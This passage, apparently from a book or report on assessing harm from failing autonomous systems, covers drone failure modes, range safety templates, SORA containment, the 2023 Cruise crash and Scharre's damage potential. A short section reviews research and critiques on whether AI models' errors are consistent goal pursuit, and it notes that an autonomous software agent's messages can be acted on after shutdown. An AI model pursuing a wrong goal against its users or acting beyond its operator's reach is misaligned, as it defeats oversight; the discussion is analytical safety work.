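Unlike falling debris, a drone with cameras responds to the people below it. Suppose a town square holds 200 people on one day in ten and is empty on the others, so that it holds 20 on average. If one failure in ten brings a drone down in the square, regardless of the day, each failure exposes an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 people.

Now suppose a fault makes the vision software mistake a crowd for a landing marker. The drone comes down in the square on every crowded day and never on an empty one. It still fails one time in ten, but the average number of people exposed is 0.1 × 200 = 20. An analyst who multiplied the landing probability by the average crowd, as the debris formula does, would underestimate this number by a factor of ten.

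People and machines also respond to the failing system. If a nearby driver has three possible responses to each of the drone's twenty decisions, the number of combined sequences rises from 10²⁰ to 30²⁰, about 3.5 billion times as many. UNIDIR notes that hidden interactions within complex systems can create feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and must infer. It also lists "flash war", an inadvertent interaction with an adversary, as a possible cause of failure.

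The loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how much the response to a fault can matter. In Scharre's account, the airspeed indicators froze in bad weather, a fault that was rare but not serious. The autopilot disengaged and the pilots took over an aircraft that was flying normally. They repeatedly misread what it was doing and, through a series of errors, stalled it. All 228 people on board died. A model of frozen airspeed indicators that left out the pilots' response would have predicted very little harm.

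Morris, Maddalon and Miner also suggest, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, that people near an autonomous system may come to trust it and take more risks around it long before anything fails. A pedestrian who has seen a hundred driverless cars stop might step out in front of the next one without looking. The three NASA researchers describe their paper as speculative and do not measure the effect. If the effect is real, a safer system could expose more people to each of its remaining failures.

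An analyst can reasonably leave human reactions out of a model of a slow delivery robot on a pavement. People usually get out of the way and drivers usually brake, so a model in which nobody moves should overestimate the harm. This isn't safe as a general rule, because reactions can also increase harm. The pilots of Flight 447 made matters worse, and a crowd may gather around a machine that has stopped.

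Reactions also matter less when nobody is around to react. A faulty survey submersible in an empty stretch of sea encounters only currents and rocks. Some failures also end before anyone can respond. The third premise therefore holds for systems that share a street, an airspace or a computer network with others, and only for failures that last long enough for others to respond.

### Random and directed errors

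Suppose a machine takes 10,000 one-metre steps, each in an independent random direction. Most of the steps cancel out. The average squared distance from the start, in square metres, equals the number of steps, so the typical distance is √10,000 = 100 metres. If the machine instead takes every step straight towards the wrong place, it ends up 10,000 metres away.

Even a slight bias in one direction eventually outweighs random movement. If each step carries the machine an average of one centimetre east and is otherwise random, the eastward drift after *n* steps is 0.01*n* metres, while the random spread is about √*n* metres. Both are 100 metres after 10,000 steps, but after a million steps the drift is 10,000 metres and the spread is only 1,000. A short test might therefore not reveal a bias that accounts for most of the machine's displacement over a long operation.

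A system that steers towards a target also corrects for disturbances. A gust that pushes a falling panel sideways changes where it lands, but a drone heading for the wrong address will return to its course after the same gust. The random disturbances that scatter falling debris may therefore barely change where the drone ends up.

A directed error can be easier to predict than a random one. An engineer who knows the wrong address in the drone's memory can predict which street it will try to land on, but she could not do the same for a loose panel. Before the failure, however, she would need the probability of every wrong address the software might adopt, which she cannot calculate from the laws of motion. Directed errors therefore increase the possible harm in every case, but they make it less predictable only if the wrong goal is unknown.

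Whether the errors of AI systems are directed is a question that researchers have begun to measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks over and over, usually at least 30 times each. They then split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and *variance* is the part that differs. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, so nine-tenths of its error is inconsistent.

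In science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the inconsistent share or a similar measure of variation rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same task, those with more reasoning or more actions were still less consistent, although their scores were similar. Within one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

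*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that a ratio does not show the size of either part. A model with very little bias and slightly more variance scores close to 1, but it might still pursue a goal against its users' interests. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the paper's researchers agreed that they had overstated some of the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

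Another problem for a consequence model is that the measure compares separate attempts, while the random-walk argument concerns the steps within one attempt. If thirty drones each fly straight to a different wrong address, and those addresses are scattered evenly around the right one, their average destination is correct. Almost all of the error is then variance, and the incoherence score is close to 1, even though each drone has travelled as far as a directed error could take it.

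The result suggests that the same fault may lead to different outcomes on different days, which makes prediction harder, but it does not show that a failing system will stay near its starting point. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. On present evidence, the fourth premise holds for systems that pursue a target and for faults that give them the wrong one, but not for sensor noise or a random choice between equally good routes.

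### Few failures and many versions

Rockets rarely fail either, so a shortage of failures cannot be the whole problem. Rocket engineers make up for the shortage by testing tanks and fragments, and the results will still apply to next year's rocket.

No equation predicts what navigation software will do with a wrong position in the way that the drag equation predicts air resistance. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that components built with machine learning may have no physics model that can consistently predict their outputs. When there is no such model, testers have to observe how the whole system behaves.

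Past records could fill the gap if they were long enough and the system stayed the same. Suppose a delivery company makes 10,000 flights a week, one flight in 5,000 fails, and one failure in fifty hurts somebody. On average, the company sees two failures a week and one harmful failure every 25 weeks. If it updates the software every week, it sees only one harmful failure for every 25 versions. The guidebook says that some systems may receive updates weekly or even daily.

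In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told delegates that each corrected error or new feature can change a system's behaviour in ways that only further testing can reveal. He thought no military could afford to keep retesting systems it continually upgrades.

A system that learns in service changes without anyone updating it. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a brown field. Tests only measure how the system behaves at the time of testing. The vehicle may also lose what it learned in training about rare but important situations because it seldom meets them.

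The world around a system may also change. An aircraft designed to navigate by satellite in a minor conflict may later have to operate where an enemy is jamming the signal. Its record from the first conflict is little help in predicting failures in the second. Reid points out that more data provide more information about a system only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that the process producing the data never changes.

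Even a long record may contain less evidence than it appears to. Scharre points out that identical systems are likely to share the same flaws, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. The eight F-22 failures revealed only one fault, and many others may remain. According to Scharre's figures, rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, and a clean record shows only that no flight has yet triggered a serious one.

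The old record can still be useful after an update, however. A change to the parcel-release mechanism probably doesn't affect the steering, so earlier steering failures are still informative. A large fleet with stable software may also collect enough failures to show how they usually end, which rocket engineers could not do with a little over 900 licensed launches. How well the fifth premise holds depends on the fleet, the update schedule and the setting as much as on the machine. It is strongest for rare, severe outcomes, which even a large fleet may not have produced.

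### Bounds without predictions

All five premises concern prediction, but a worst-case bound does not require predicting what the system will do. The lost drone's limit of 10.8 kilometres in still air holds whether its errors are random or directed, and whether or not anyone has seen it fail before. It also holds after a software update, provided the update does not change the drone's top speed or battery life.

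This is a strong argument against the view that nothing useful can be calculated. It is also why much of the later work on autonomous systems tries to compute or restrict the states a system could reach instead of predicting what it will do.

Reactions are harder to deal with, because they can cause harm outside the area the drone can reach. If it flies into the approach to an airport, controllers may divert a dozen aircraft, and the effects will spread well beyond 10.8 kilometres. To include those effects, the analyst also has to set limits on what the controllers and pilots could do. The resulting bound on harm may be too wide to help anyone decide whether to allow the flight.

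### Which systems the argument covers

The table applies the premises to four examples. The sequences multiply in all four, so for the second premise the table shows whether different sequences lead to different outcomes.

| System | Keeps acting after a wrong decision | Different sequences, different outcomes | Others react | Steady error possible | Record soon out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
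| Robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | No | No |
| Survey submersible in empty sea, fixed software | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
| Delivery drone in a city, weekly updates | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software agent with email and payment access, weekly updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first two premises hold for every autonomous system that makes repeated choices, and they are not enough to make the calculation fail. The vacuum cleaner satisfies both, yet an analyst could model it much like falling debris, by simulating its random turns a few thousand times, mapping how often it reaches each part of the floor, and multiplying that frequency by the value of whatever stands there.

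The submersible needs a different calculation because it may hold a wrong course for hours. But if its software and surroundings stay the same, its operator can study the faults that produce wrong courses and use the results for years. The drone also reacts to its surroundings and gets frequent software updates, so a forecast of its behaviour will be less reliable and go out of date sooner. Its battery and top speed still limit where it can go.

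The software agent meets every condition in the table and has no battery or top speed to limit it. It can send a message to another continent in a second, and the recipient may act on that message after the operator has shut the agent down.

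## Grouping failures by the behaviour they produce

A delivery drone can follow too many sequences of decisions to simulate them all. Engineers who test missiles and drones simplify the problem by grouping failures according to what the vehicle does next. Rocket analysts do this when they treat a broken pump and a blocked fuel line as the same loss of thrust. For a vehicle that steers itself, the method depends on the analyst being able to list the ways it might behave.

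### From faults to response modes

A *failure response mode* is a vehicle behaviour that several faults can produce. A jammed servo (the small motor that moves a control surface), a failed autopilot and ice on the wing can all leave an aircraft unable to use its control surfaces properly, so they belong to one mode. If their probabilities per flight are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the mode has a probability of about 0.0004. The analyst simulates the mode once and weights the result by that probability. If an engineer later finds a fourth fault with the same effect, the analyst adds its probability to the mode's total and reuses the simulations.

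The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), a guide for American test ranges, groups 25 causes of uncontrolled flight under seven hazardous conditions, such as loss of propulsion and loss of electrical power. An analyst who runs 300 simulations of each cause at each of 600 moments in a ten-minute flight would need 4.5 million runs. Simulating the seven conditions instead would take 1.26 million. The saving is larger for an aircraft with thousands of possible faults.

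Some of the seven conditions, however, do not determine what the aircraft does. After losing its radio link, a drone may hover, land, fly home or carry on, depending on its programming, so an analyst has to split "loss of link" into several modes before simulating it. The Range Commanders Council also warned that its tables were generic and incomplete.

### The Range Safety Template Toolkit

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation and the company Aerospace Concepts built the Range Safety Template Toolkit around failure response modes. They first used it for air-launched missiles, then for hypersonic test rockets and to check the safety of the Japanese Hayabusa capsule's return to Australia in 2010. By 2012 they were proposing it for drones. The toolkit produces a *safety template*, a map of where the vehicle might come down and how likely it is to land in each place.

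The analyst works through six steps:

1. She builds a flight model with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. The rotations matter because a jammed control surface changes the flight path by turning the aircraft.
2. She lays the planned route over a map as a series of waypoints and simulates thousands of healthy flights, varying the properties of the vehicle and the mission slightly each time. This gives her a realistic spread of speeds and attitudes at each point on the route.
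3. She triggers each response mode at points all along the route and simulates the rest of the flight. If the vehicle breaks up, a simpler model with three degrees of freedom follows the debris.
4. She records every point where something hits the ground.
5. She turns the impact points into a smooth probability density.
6. She draws contours around the areas where the risk exceeds chosen levels.

The fifth step uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth hump over each impact point and adds the humps together:

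f(x) = (1 / nh²) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here xᵢ are the *n* impact points, K is the shape of the hump and *h* is its width. If *h* is too small, the gaps between simulated impacts look safe. If it is too large, the estimate spreads the risk over ground that the vehicle rarely hits. The analyst does this for each mode *k* and adds the results, weighted by the probability of each mode:

f(x) = Σₖ pₖ fₖ(x)

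The simulations take days or weeks on several hundred computers. A safety officer can then use the stored impact points to produce a template in minutes or hours on a single machine. If a template overlaps a valuable building, the officer can consider adding a flight termination system or a line that the vehicle must not cross, taking into account the chance that the safeguard fails.

The developers checked the toolkit against radar tracks from HyShot 2, a 2002 hypersonic flight experiment, and found a close match after correcting for known differences. This supports the flight model, but one flight is very little evidence about a dozen rare failure modes. The developers acknowledge that guided weapons usually don't fly often enough for a proper statistical comparison.

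### Two options for software and guidance faults

A jammed servo has a limited range of effects, which engineers can measure on a bench, but a software or guidance fault may send the vehicle almost anywhere. For such a fault, the toolkit lets the analyst either describe it accurately and assign it a probability, or assume a wide range of possible effects and a high probability that it will occur.

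When engineers know the fault, it is better to describe it accurately. For example, if a drone might return to an outdated home position, the analyst can simulate that flight. She cannot describe bugs that nobody has found, so she has to use the cautious assumption for those.

That assumption is less cautious than it looks, because spreading the effects widely lowers the calculated risk at each place. Suppose a drone could come down anywhere within 366 square kilometres, the area the lost drone could reach on twelve minutes of battery. A guidance fault occurs on one flight in 1,000 and always sends the drone to the same school, whose grounds cover 0.01 square kilometres. The true probability of a crash at the school is 0.001 per flight. An analyst who spread the impacts evenly over the whole area would calculate 0.001 × 0.01/366, or about 0.00000003. Even if she assumed the fault occurred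 on every flight, she would get only 0.00003, which is too low by a factor of 37.

The developers had a similar problem with uncertain data about experimental vehicles, and their method would help here too. They run one scenario in which the uncertain values vary widely and several in which they vary less. They then scale up the wide result until it is at least as high as every narrow result everywhere. An analyst could add a scenario in which the drone flies straight to the school and raise the estimate to match, but she would have to think of the school first. To cover every possible destination, she would have to assume a risk of 0.001 everywhere within range, which would be a worst-case bound for each place rather than a prediction.

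### How a drone comes down

Drone analysts usually consider four kinds of descent. A drone may fall like a stone, glide, come down under a parachute or fly away. In a *fly-away*, the drone stays in the air under power but no longer responds to its operator. The table compares the four kinds of descent for a drone at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second.

| Descent | Assumption | Farthest landing point | Area within that distance |
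|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic fall | No air resistance | 68 m | 0.015 km² |
| Parachute | Falls at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind | 200 m | 0.13 km² |
| Glide | Winged drone, lift ten times drag | 1,000 m | 3.1 km² |
| Fly-away | Twelve minutes of battery, still air | 10,800 m | 366 km² |

The fly-away area is about 25,000 times as large as the area for a ballistic fall. Height limits the distance travelled in the other three descents, so an operator can reduce their hazard areas by flying lower. At a height of 50 metres, the ballistic distance shrinks to 48 metres and the gliding distance to 500 metres. Flying lower doesn't change the fly-away distance, which depends on the remaining battery, so the hazard area for a fly-away is largest just after take-off.

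Project Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk* models how fly-aways start from four contributing failures: a compass error, a lost radio link, a home point that the drone cannot reach, and a loss of satellite navigation. A drone can usually survive any one of them. For example, an operator can still control a drone that has lost satellite navigation, and a drone that has lost its radio link can still navigate home. In the model, a fly-away starts only when at least two of the failures happen together.

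The failures are not always independent. In one of Project Altiscope's scenarios, a nearby radio transmitter cuts the link and disturbs the compass at the same time, so the drone correctly starts its return-home routine but flies the wrong way. If each failure had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of two or more would be about 0.0006. If a drone also met such a transmitter on 1 per cent of flights, double failures would be at least 17 times as common. The researchers had no exact failure rates for individual drone models, so their results show which failures matter most under assumed rates, not how often fly-aways occur.

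Once two of these systems have failed, the drone's behaviour may be unpredictable because it depends on the manufacturer's configuration and the user's settings. "Fly-away" therefore groups flights that have little in common except that the drone still has power, so a single set of simulations cannot represent them all.

### How American test ranges approve drone flights

American test ranges use separate standards for ballistic missiles and drones. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), known as RCC 323-18, covers experimental drones without a certificate of airworthiness. Analysts should normally use RCC 321 for ballistic missiles and the suborbital and re-entry vehicles they launch. Under RCC 323-18, a drone test must be no riskier than operating or testing a piloted aircraft. A range commander can accept the risk to people on the ground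 in one of three ways.

The drone can qualify by *containment*, which means staying over unpopulated ground. Range staff have to check that the area is empty and look for failures that could take the drone outside it. In its 2001 guide, the Range Commanders Council suggested comparing the drone's maximum range with the distance to the edge of the empty area. If the edge is 8 kilometres away and the drone can fly 10.8 kilometres, it could leave. The test range may then require an independent termination system, or evidence that the return-home software is reliable.

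The drone can also qualify by *calculated risk*, if it is expected to cause fewer than one casualty per million flight hours. Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours and has a casualty area of 10 square metres, or 0.00001 square kilometres. It reaches the limit over land with 100 people per square kilometre, since 0.001 × 0.00001 × 100 is one in a million. If one crash in a hundred is a fly-away that ends in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, fly-aways alone reach half the limit.

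Like the FAA's expected casualties, this figure depends on the probability of failure, which is hard to estimate for an experimental drone. Containment avoids the problem, and the Range Commanders Council noted that ranges typically use it when they cannot predict that probability.

The third way is *qualitative judgement*. A range commander may use it when there is too little information for a calculation, when the range cannot contain the hazard, or when there is a compelling need for the test data. The commander has to understand the limits of the analysis and accept the remaining risk. Without a compelling need, the range should avoid the test. Qualitative judgement at least makes someone responsible for the decision, but it does not quantify the possible harm.

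The Range Commanders Council also requires test teams to consider unexpected flight behaviour in drones with few flight hours. The teams can prepare contingency plans, change the test or accept particular outcomes. The council sensibly recognises that the list of response modes for a new drone may be incomplete, but its requirement does not help teams complete it.

### Containment under SORA

Many civil operators follow a different method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), set out in *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, included SORA's ten steps in its *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which describes acceptable ways to comply with European drone rules. SORA aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. RCC 323-18 uses the same number, but the American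 limit is stricter because it also counts serious injuries.

An operator using SORA divides the surroundings into zones. The drone normally stays in the *flight geography*. If it leaves, it enters the surrounding *contingency volume*, where the crew must try to bring it back. These two zones make up the *operational volume*. A drone that leaves this volume should come down in the *ground risk buffer* around it. The *adjacent area* is beyond the buffer, and the drone might crash there after a fly-away.

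The buffer mainly covers the shorter descents. EASA (2023) describes a simple rule for rotary-wing drones that makes the buffer as wide as the drone's maximum flight height. A drone that flies up to 100 metres needs a 100-metre buffer. That covers the ballistic fall in the table but not the parachute descent, which can drift 200 metres. An operator can instead calculate the buffer from the wind, the system's delays and the parachute's behaviour.

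Fly-aways come under the containment requirements. CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation*, an online calculator based on SORA 2.5, sets the outer limit of the adjacent area at the distance the drone can fly in three minutes at maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second covers 2.7 kilometres in three minutes, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. With twelve minutes of battery, it could fly 10.8 kilometres. Measured from a single point, the adjacent area is about a fifth of the area the drone could reach. A town 8 kilometres away would be within reach but would not affect the containment requirement.

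Under the three-minute rule, operators do not have to count everyone within a drone's full range, which would be excessive if most fly-aways end early. JARUS defines SORA's adjacent area as the ground where one could reasonably expect a crash after a fly-away. This is a judgement about likelihood, so a drone could still fly beyond that area.

The required containment is low, medium or high, depending on the drone's size, the population density of the adjacent area, any large outdoor gatherings within a kilometre, and how reliably the operator must keep control. The UK CAA's *COR*, a set of requirements based on SORA, has four criteria, which concern keeping the drone in the operational volume, ending the flight if it leaves, defining the buffer and keeping the drone inside it. The last criterion does not apply when the required containment is low.

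SORA also grades the evidence that a safeguard works. At low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it works. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence such as tests, and high assurance requires verification by a competent third party. The overall rating is the lower of the safeguard's quality and its assurance, so a high-quality cut-off system backed only by a declaration is rated low.

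SORA differs from RCC 323-18 mainly in allowing a city to lie next to the buffer around the flight area, if the containment is robust enough. An American range commander who relies on containment has to keep the drone over unpopulated land. SORA is therefore far more useful for deliveries, but safety depends more heavily on containment, which may fail.

*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the Estonian transport authority's register, describes a fly-away as a chain of events in which the operator loses control, the drone does not crash inside the operational volume or the buffer, containment fails, and the drone flies out. For an operation at the second of SORA's six assurance levels, the document assumes less than one loss of control per hundred flight hours. If one in ten of those losses did not end in a crash inside the two zones, and containment failed once in a hundred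 times, there would be less than one fly-away per 100,000 hours.

This multiplication is valid only if the containment's failure rate applies to the situations in which it is needed. If the containment used the same wrong position as the drone's navigation software, it might fail every time. Fly-aways would then happen once per 1,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

### Are drones like guided weapons?

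The developers of the Australian toolkit argued that authorities could manage drones under the same or similar arrangements as guided weapons. A cruise missile and a drone both follow waypoints, and faults in their engines or control surfaces produce similar behaviour. Engineers can therefore reuse much of the flight model and apply the same criteria for casualties and property damage. To estimate the risk to other aircraft, the developers proposed treating air traffic as targets that the drone had to avoid, since their missile models already calculated how close a missile would come to its target.

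There is a strong case for grouping failures by behaviour when a drone follows a fixed route over a test range. The drone's response to a jammed servo depends on aerodynamics, and the officer can calculate the impact points without knowing who is below. A template also has an advantage over SORA's fixed zones because it shows which parts of the area are most at risk.

The case for grouping failures by behaviour is weaker when the vehicle's behaviour depends on its surroundings. The developers noted that a waypoint-following vehicle may be able to change its route during flight. They also expected the last moments before a mid-air collision to be the main challenge, because pilots, air traffic controllers and automatic avoidance systems may all react. They suggested starting with cautious assumptions about these reactions and adding detail later. This is reasonable for two aircraft with published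 avoidance procedures, but it would be much harder for a drone that uses a camera to choose a landing place in a crowded street.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how a list of response modes can fail for a vehicle that responds to its surroundings. The crash is a test of the idea of grouping failures by behaviour, but not of the Australian toolkit, because nobody had used the toolkit on this vehicle.

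On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before its final stop, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

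Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into one timeline. The car braked too late and hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour (30 kilometres per hour). Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour (12 kilometres per hour). Remote operators connected when it was already pulling over. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. The woman survived with severe injuries.

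The car pulled over because its software had mistaken the run-over for a side impact. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

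According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. He describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system can work as built and still be inadequate for the situation. Yet Cruise recalled the software a month after the crash. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* held by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, names the collision detection subsystem as the component involved. The recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all of them had the defect. If failure is defined by the operator's intentions, the car failed as soon as it moved off with a person underneath.

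A list of broken parts would have missed this failure, but an analyst listing behaviours could easily have written down that a car might stay where it is, pull over or drive on after a collision. Pulling over was even part of the design. The analyst's mistake would have been to treat it as almost harmless, as it usually is when a car moves a few metres at low speed along a clear road.

The collision had put a person under the car, and the software's error about the collision made the car move. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The fault was therefore most likely to make the car pull over when doing so was most dangerous, so the average number of people in its path was irrelevant, as with the drone that mistakes a crowd for a landing marker.

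The toolkit's cautious option might have revealed the problem. An analyst could have assumed that, after any collision, the car might move as far as its programming allowed with someone underneath. Koopman reports that the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet (30 metres) if it had not detected that a wheel was slipping. That worst case would have been a good reason to keep the car still until a person had checked. Staying still has drawbacks too, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews, but these are easier to accept than the risk of dragging someone.

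Past experience would probably not have revealed the danger. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

Other crashes also suggest that the designers of self-driving cars had an incomplete list. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four categories. Half followed apparent false detections, such as when a car braked for an obstacle that was not there, and a third involved unexpected actions by others. Missed detections accounted for 10 per cent and planning mistakes for 7 per cent. The designers had anticipated only these last two categories, which together made up 17 per cent of the crashes.

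These categories describe causes, however, and the resulting behaviour was often ordinary. A car that brakes for a non-existent obstacle makes an emergency stop, which any list of behaviours would include. The stop is harmful because the driver behind does not expect it. An analyst could therefore list the right behaviour and still misjudge its consequences, as in the Cruise crash.

### When a list of modes can be complete

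No one can show that a list is complete if it contains only the behaviours that engineers have seen or imagined. An analyst can get a complete list by dividing up the physical possibilities instead. After a failure, a drone either has thrust or does not. If it has thrust, it can either steer or not. This gives three modes:

- *No thrust*: the drone falls, glides or descends under a parachute.
- *Thrust without steering*: the drone flies on, turns or tumbles under power.
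- *Thrust and steering*: the drone can carry out any sequence of actions that its software selects.

Every airborne failure belongs to one of these modes, including failures that nobody has imagined. But the third mode contains almost the whole decision space, so the list is not much help in predicting where the drone will land. It is useful for prediction only if the drone's behaviour within each mode varies little enough to simulate and the analyst can work out who is exposed.

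A falling rocket stage meets both conditions. A drone over an empty range nearly meets them if an independent device cuts its motors soon after it leaves its route, because the two powered modes then end in a fall after a short delay. The device has to work when the drone's own navigation is wrong, or the third mode will again have its full range.

After a collision, a car can either move or stay still. Cruise's engineers could have listed both behaviours before the crash, but to see the danger they would also have had to ask whether someone might be under the car when it moved.

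## How much harm is possible before someone intervenes

If a failed machine can still do almost anything, listing its likely behaviours does not narrow down the possible consequences much. An analyst can assess what Scharre calls *damage potential*, the harm a system could do before a human can step in, without such a list. She needs to know how fast the machine acts, what it carries and how long people take to stop it, and she can estimate all three before anything has failed.

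### What damage potential depends on

Scharre names several factors that determine the damage potential of a weapon:

- *Inherent hazard* is the harm the task can cause if the machine does it wrongly. It depends partly on the surroundings, so a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street.
- *Speed* is how quickly one action follows another.
- *Time to correction* runs from the start of the failure until a human puts it right.
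- *Stock* is the ammunition on board. For other machines it could be fuel, chemicals or money.
- *Geographic reach* is how far the machine can go to cause harm.

Scharre describes these factors in words and does not combine them in an equation. A paraphrase in symbols would be

D = min(r × t, S) × h

Here r is the number of actions per minute, t is the number of minutes from failure to correction, S is the number of actions the stock allows, and h is the harm per action. Reach affects h, because a machine that can travel further may find a more vulnerable target. The result is an estimate if the analyst uses typical values, and a worst-case bound only if the analyst uses the fastest rate, the longest delay and the most harmful action.

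A hypothetical crop-spraying drone carries 20 litres of weedkiller and releases 2 litres a minute. Each litre it sprays on the wrong field ruins 500 square metres of crop. If the farmer stops it after four minutes, it will have ruined 4,000 square metres. After ten minutes the tank is empty and the damage has reached its maximum of 10,000 square metres. Checking the drone every 15 minutes instead of every 30 would not lower that maximum, because the tank could still empty between checks, but filling the tank only halfway would halve it.

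The time to correction includes the time it takes to notice the failure, decide what to do and do it. If a driver takes two seconds to react, a car travels 56 metres in that time at 100 kilometres per hour, but less than 3 metres at 5 kilometres per hour. Scharre argues that a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver in fast, dense traffic only an illusion of control, but that it could be a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive driver.

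A remote operator also needs a working link to the machine. Scharre sorts uncrewed weapons by what they do when the link breaks. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets a human has already approved. A *fail-dangerous* weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a *fail-deadly* weapon keeps choosing new targets. With a fail-deadly weapon, the analyst has to assume that nobody can intervene until it runs out of ammunition or ends its mission.

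At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval while a human supervises. According to Scharre, these weapons are installed on ships, bases and vehicles where people are present and can disable them by hand. A distant operator can intervene only through software, and a hacker who caused a failure might also block the command to stop.

### Many copies with one flaw

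Fifty spraying drones with the same faulty map could ruin 50 hectares. Scharre uses *aggregate damage potential* to mean the total harm that all systems of one type operating at the same time could do before someone intervenes. He thinks militaries have to consider it because identical weapons tend to share flaws.

A shared flaw can make large failures more likely without changing the average harm. Suppose each of 100 drones fails on one day in 1,000. The average is 0.1 failures a day whether they fail independently or together. If they fail independently, two or more fail on the same day about once in 215 days, and all 100 practically never do. If they always fail together, all 100 fail once in 1,000 days.

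Multiplying the harm one unit could do by the size of the fleet can overstate the danger, because a flaw causes harm only in the units where something triggers it. A flaw disabled eight F-22s because all eight crossed the International Date Line, and an error in a map affects only the drones that use that part of the map. A hacker or a bad update, however, could affect every unit at once.

A large fleet also takes longer to stop if the operator has to stop each machine individually. Suppose a farmer notices the problem after four minutes and then needs 30 seconds to stop each of her 50 drones. She reaches 11 of them before their tanks are empty. The fleet releases 934 of its 1,000 litres, so her intervention saves less than 7 per cent. A single command to the whole fleet after four minutes would have saved 60 per cent.

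### Four weapons that attack radars

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software to find enemy radars. Two exist: HARM, an American missile fired at a known or likely radar, and Harpy, which circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones. Scharre supposes that the software makes the same mistake in all four, identifying friendly or civilian objects as targets.

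| Weapon | Who selects the target | Room to search | Wrong targets before a human can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Human | Small area, about 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | Weapon | Wide area, over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | Human | Wide area, but each missile searches only near its approved target | One |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Weapon | Possibly thousands of miles, 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

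The two drones differ most clearly in how much harm they could do before someone intervenes. If each carried six missiles, the one that needs approval might destroy one wrong target before its controller stopped it, while the other could destroy six.

Scharre gives Harpy greater damage potential than HARM because it has more time and space in which to find a wrong target. That makes a mistake more likely, but either weapon can hit only one target, and their warheads might be the same size. Harpy's worst case is worse only if its wider search area contains something more harmful to hit. Scharre defines damage potential as an amount of damage, but here he argues from the probability of a mistake.

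Harpy's long flight increases the possible harm when an operator launches several. Suppose he fires one weapon every ten minutes and learns of a mistake only when the first one strikes. If the weapons are HARMs, the first would strike before he fired the second. If they are Harpies, the first might circle for two and a half hours, by which time he would have launched 15, and he might not be able to recall those still in the air.

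Counting targets also leaves out any war an attack might start. Scharre points out that a military could send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, which it could not do with a Harpy. If the drone then attacked a genuine enemy radar, a single missile could start a war, and the harm per action would have little to do with the size of the warhead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

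During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre uses these cases to argue that a human can limit the damage from a failure without preventing the failure itself.

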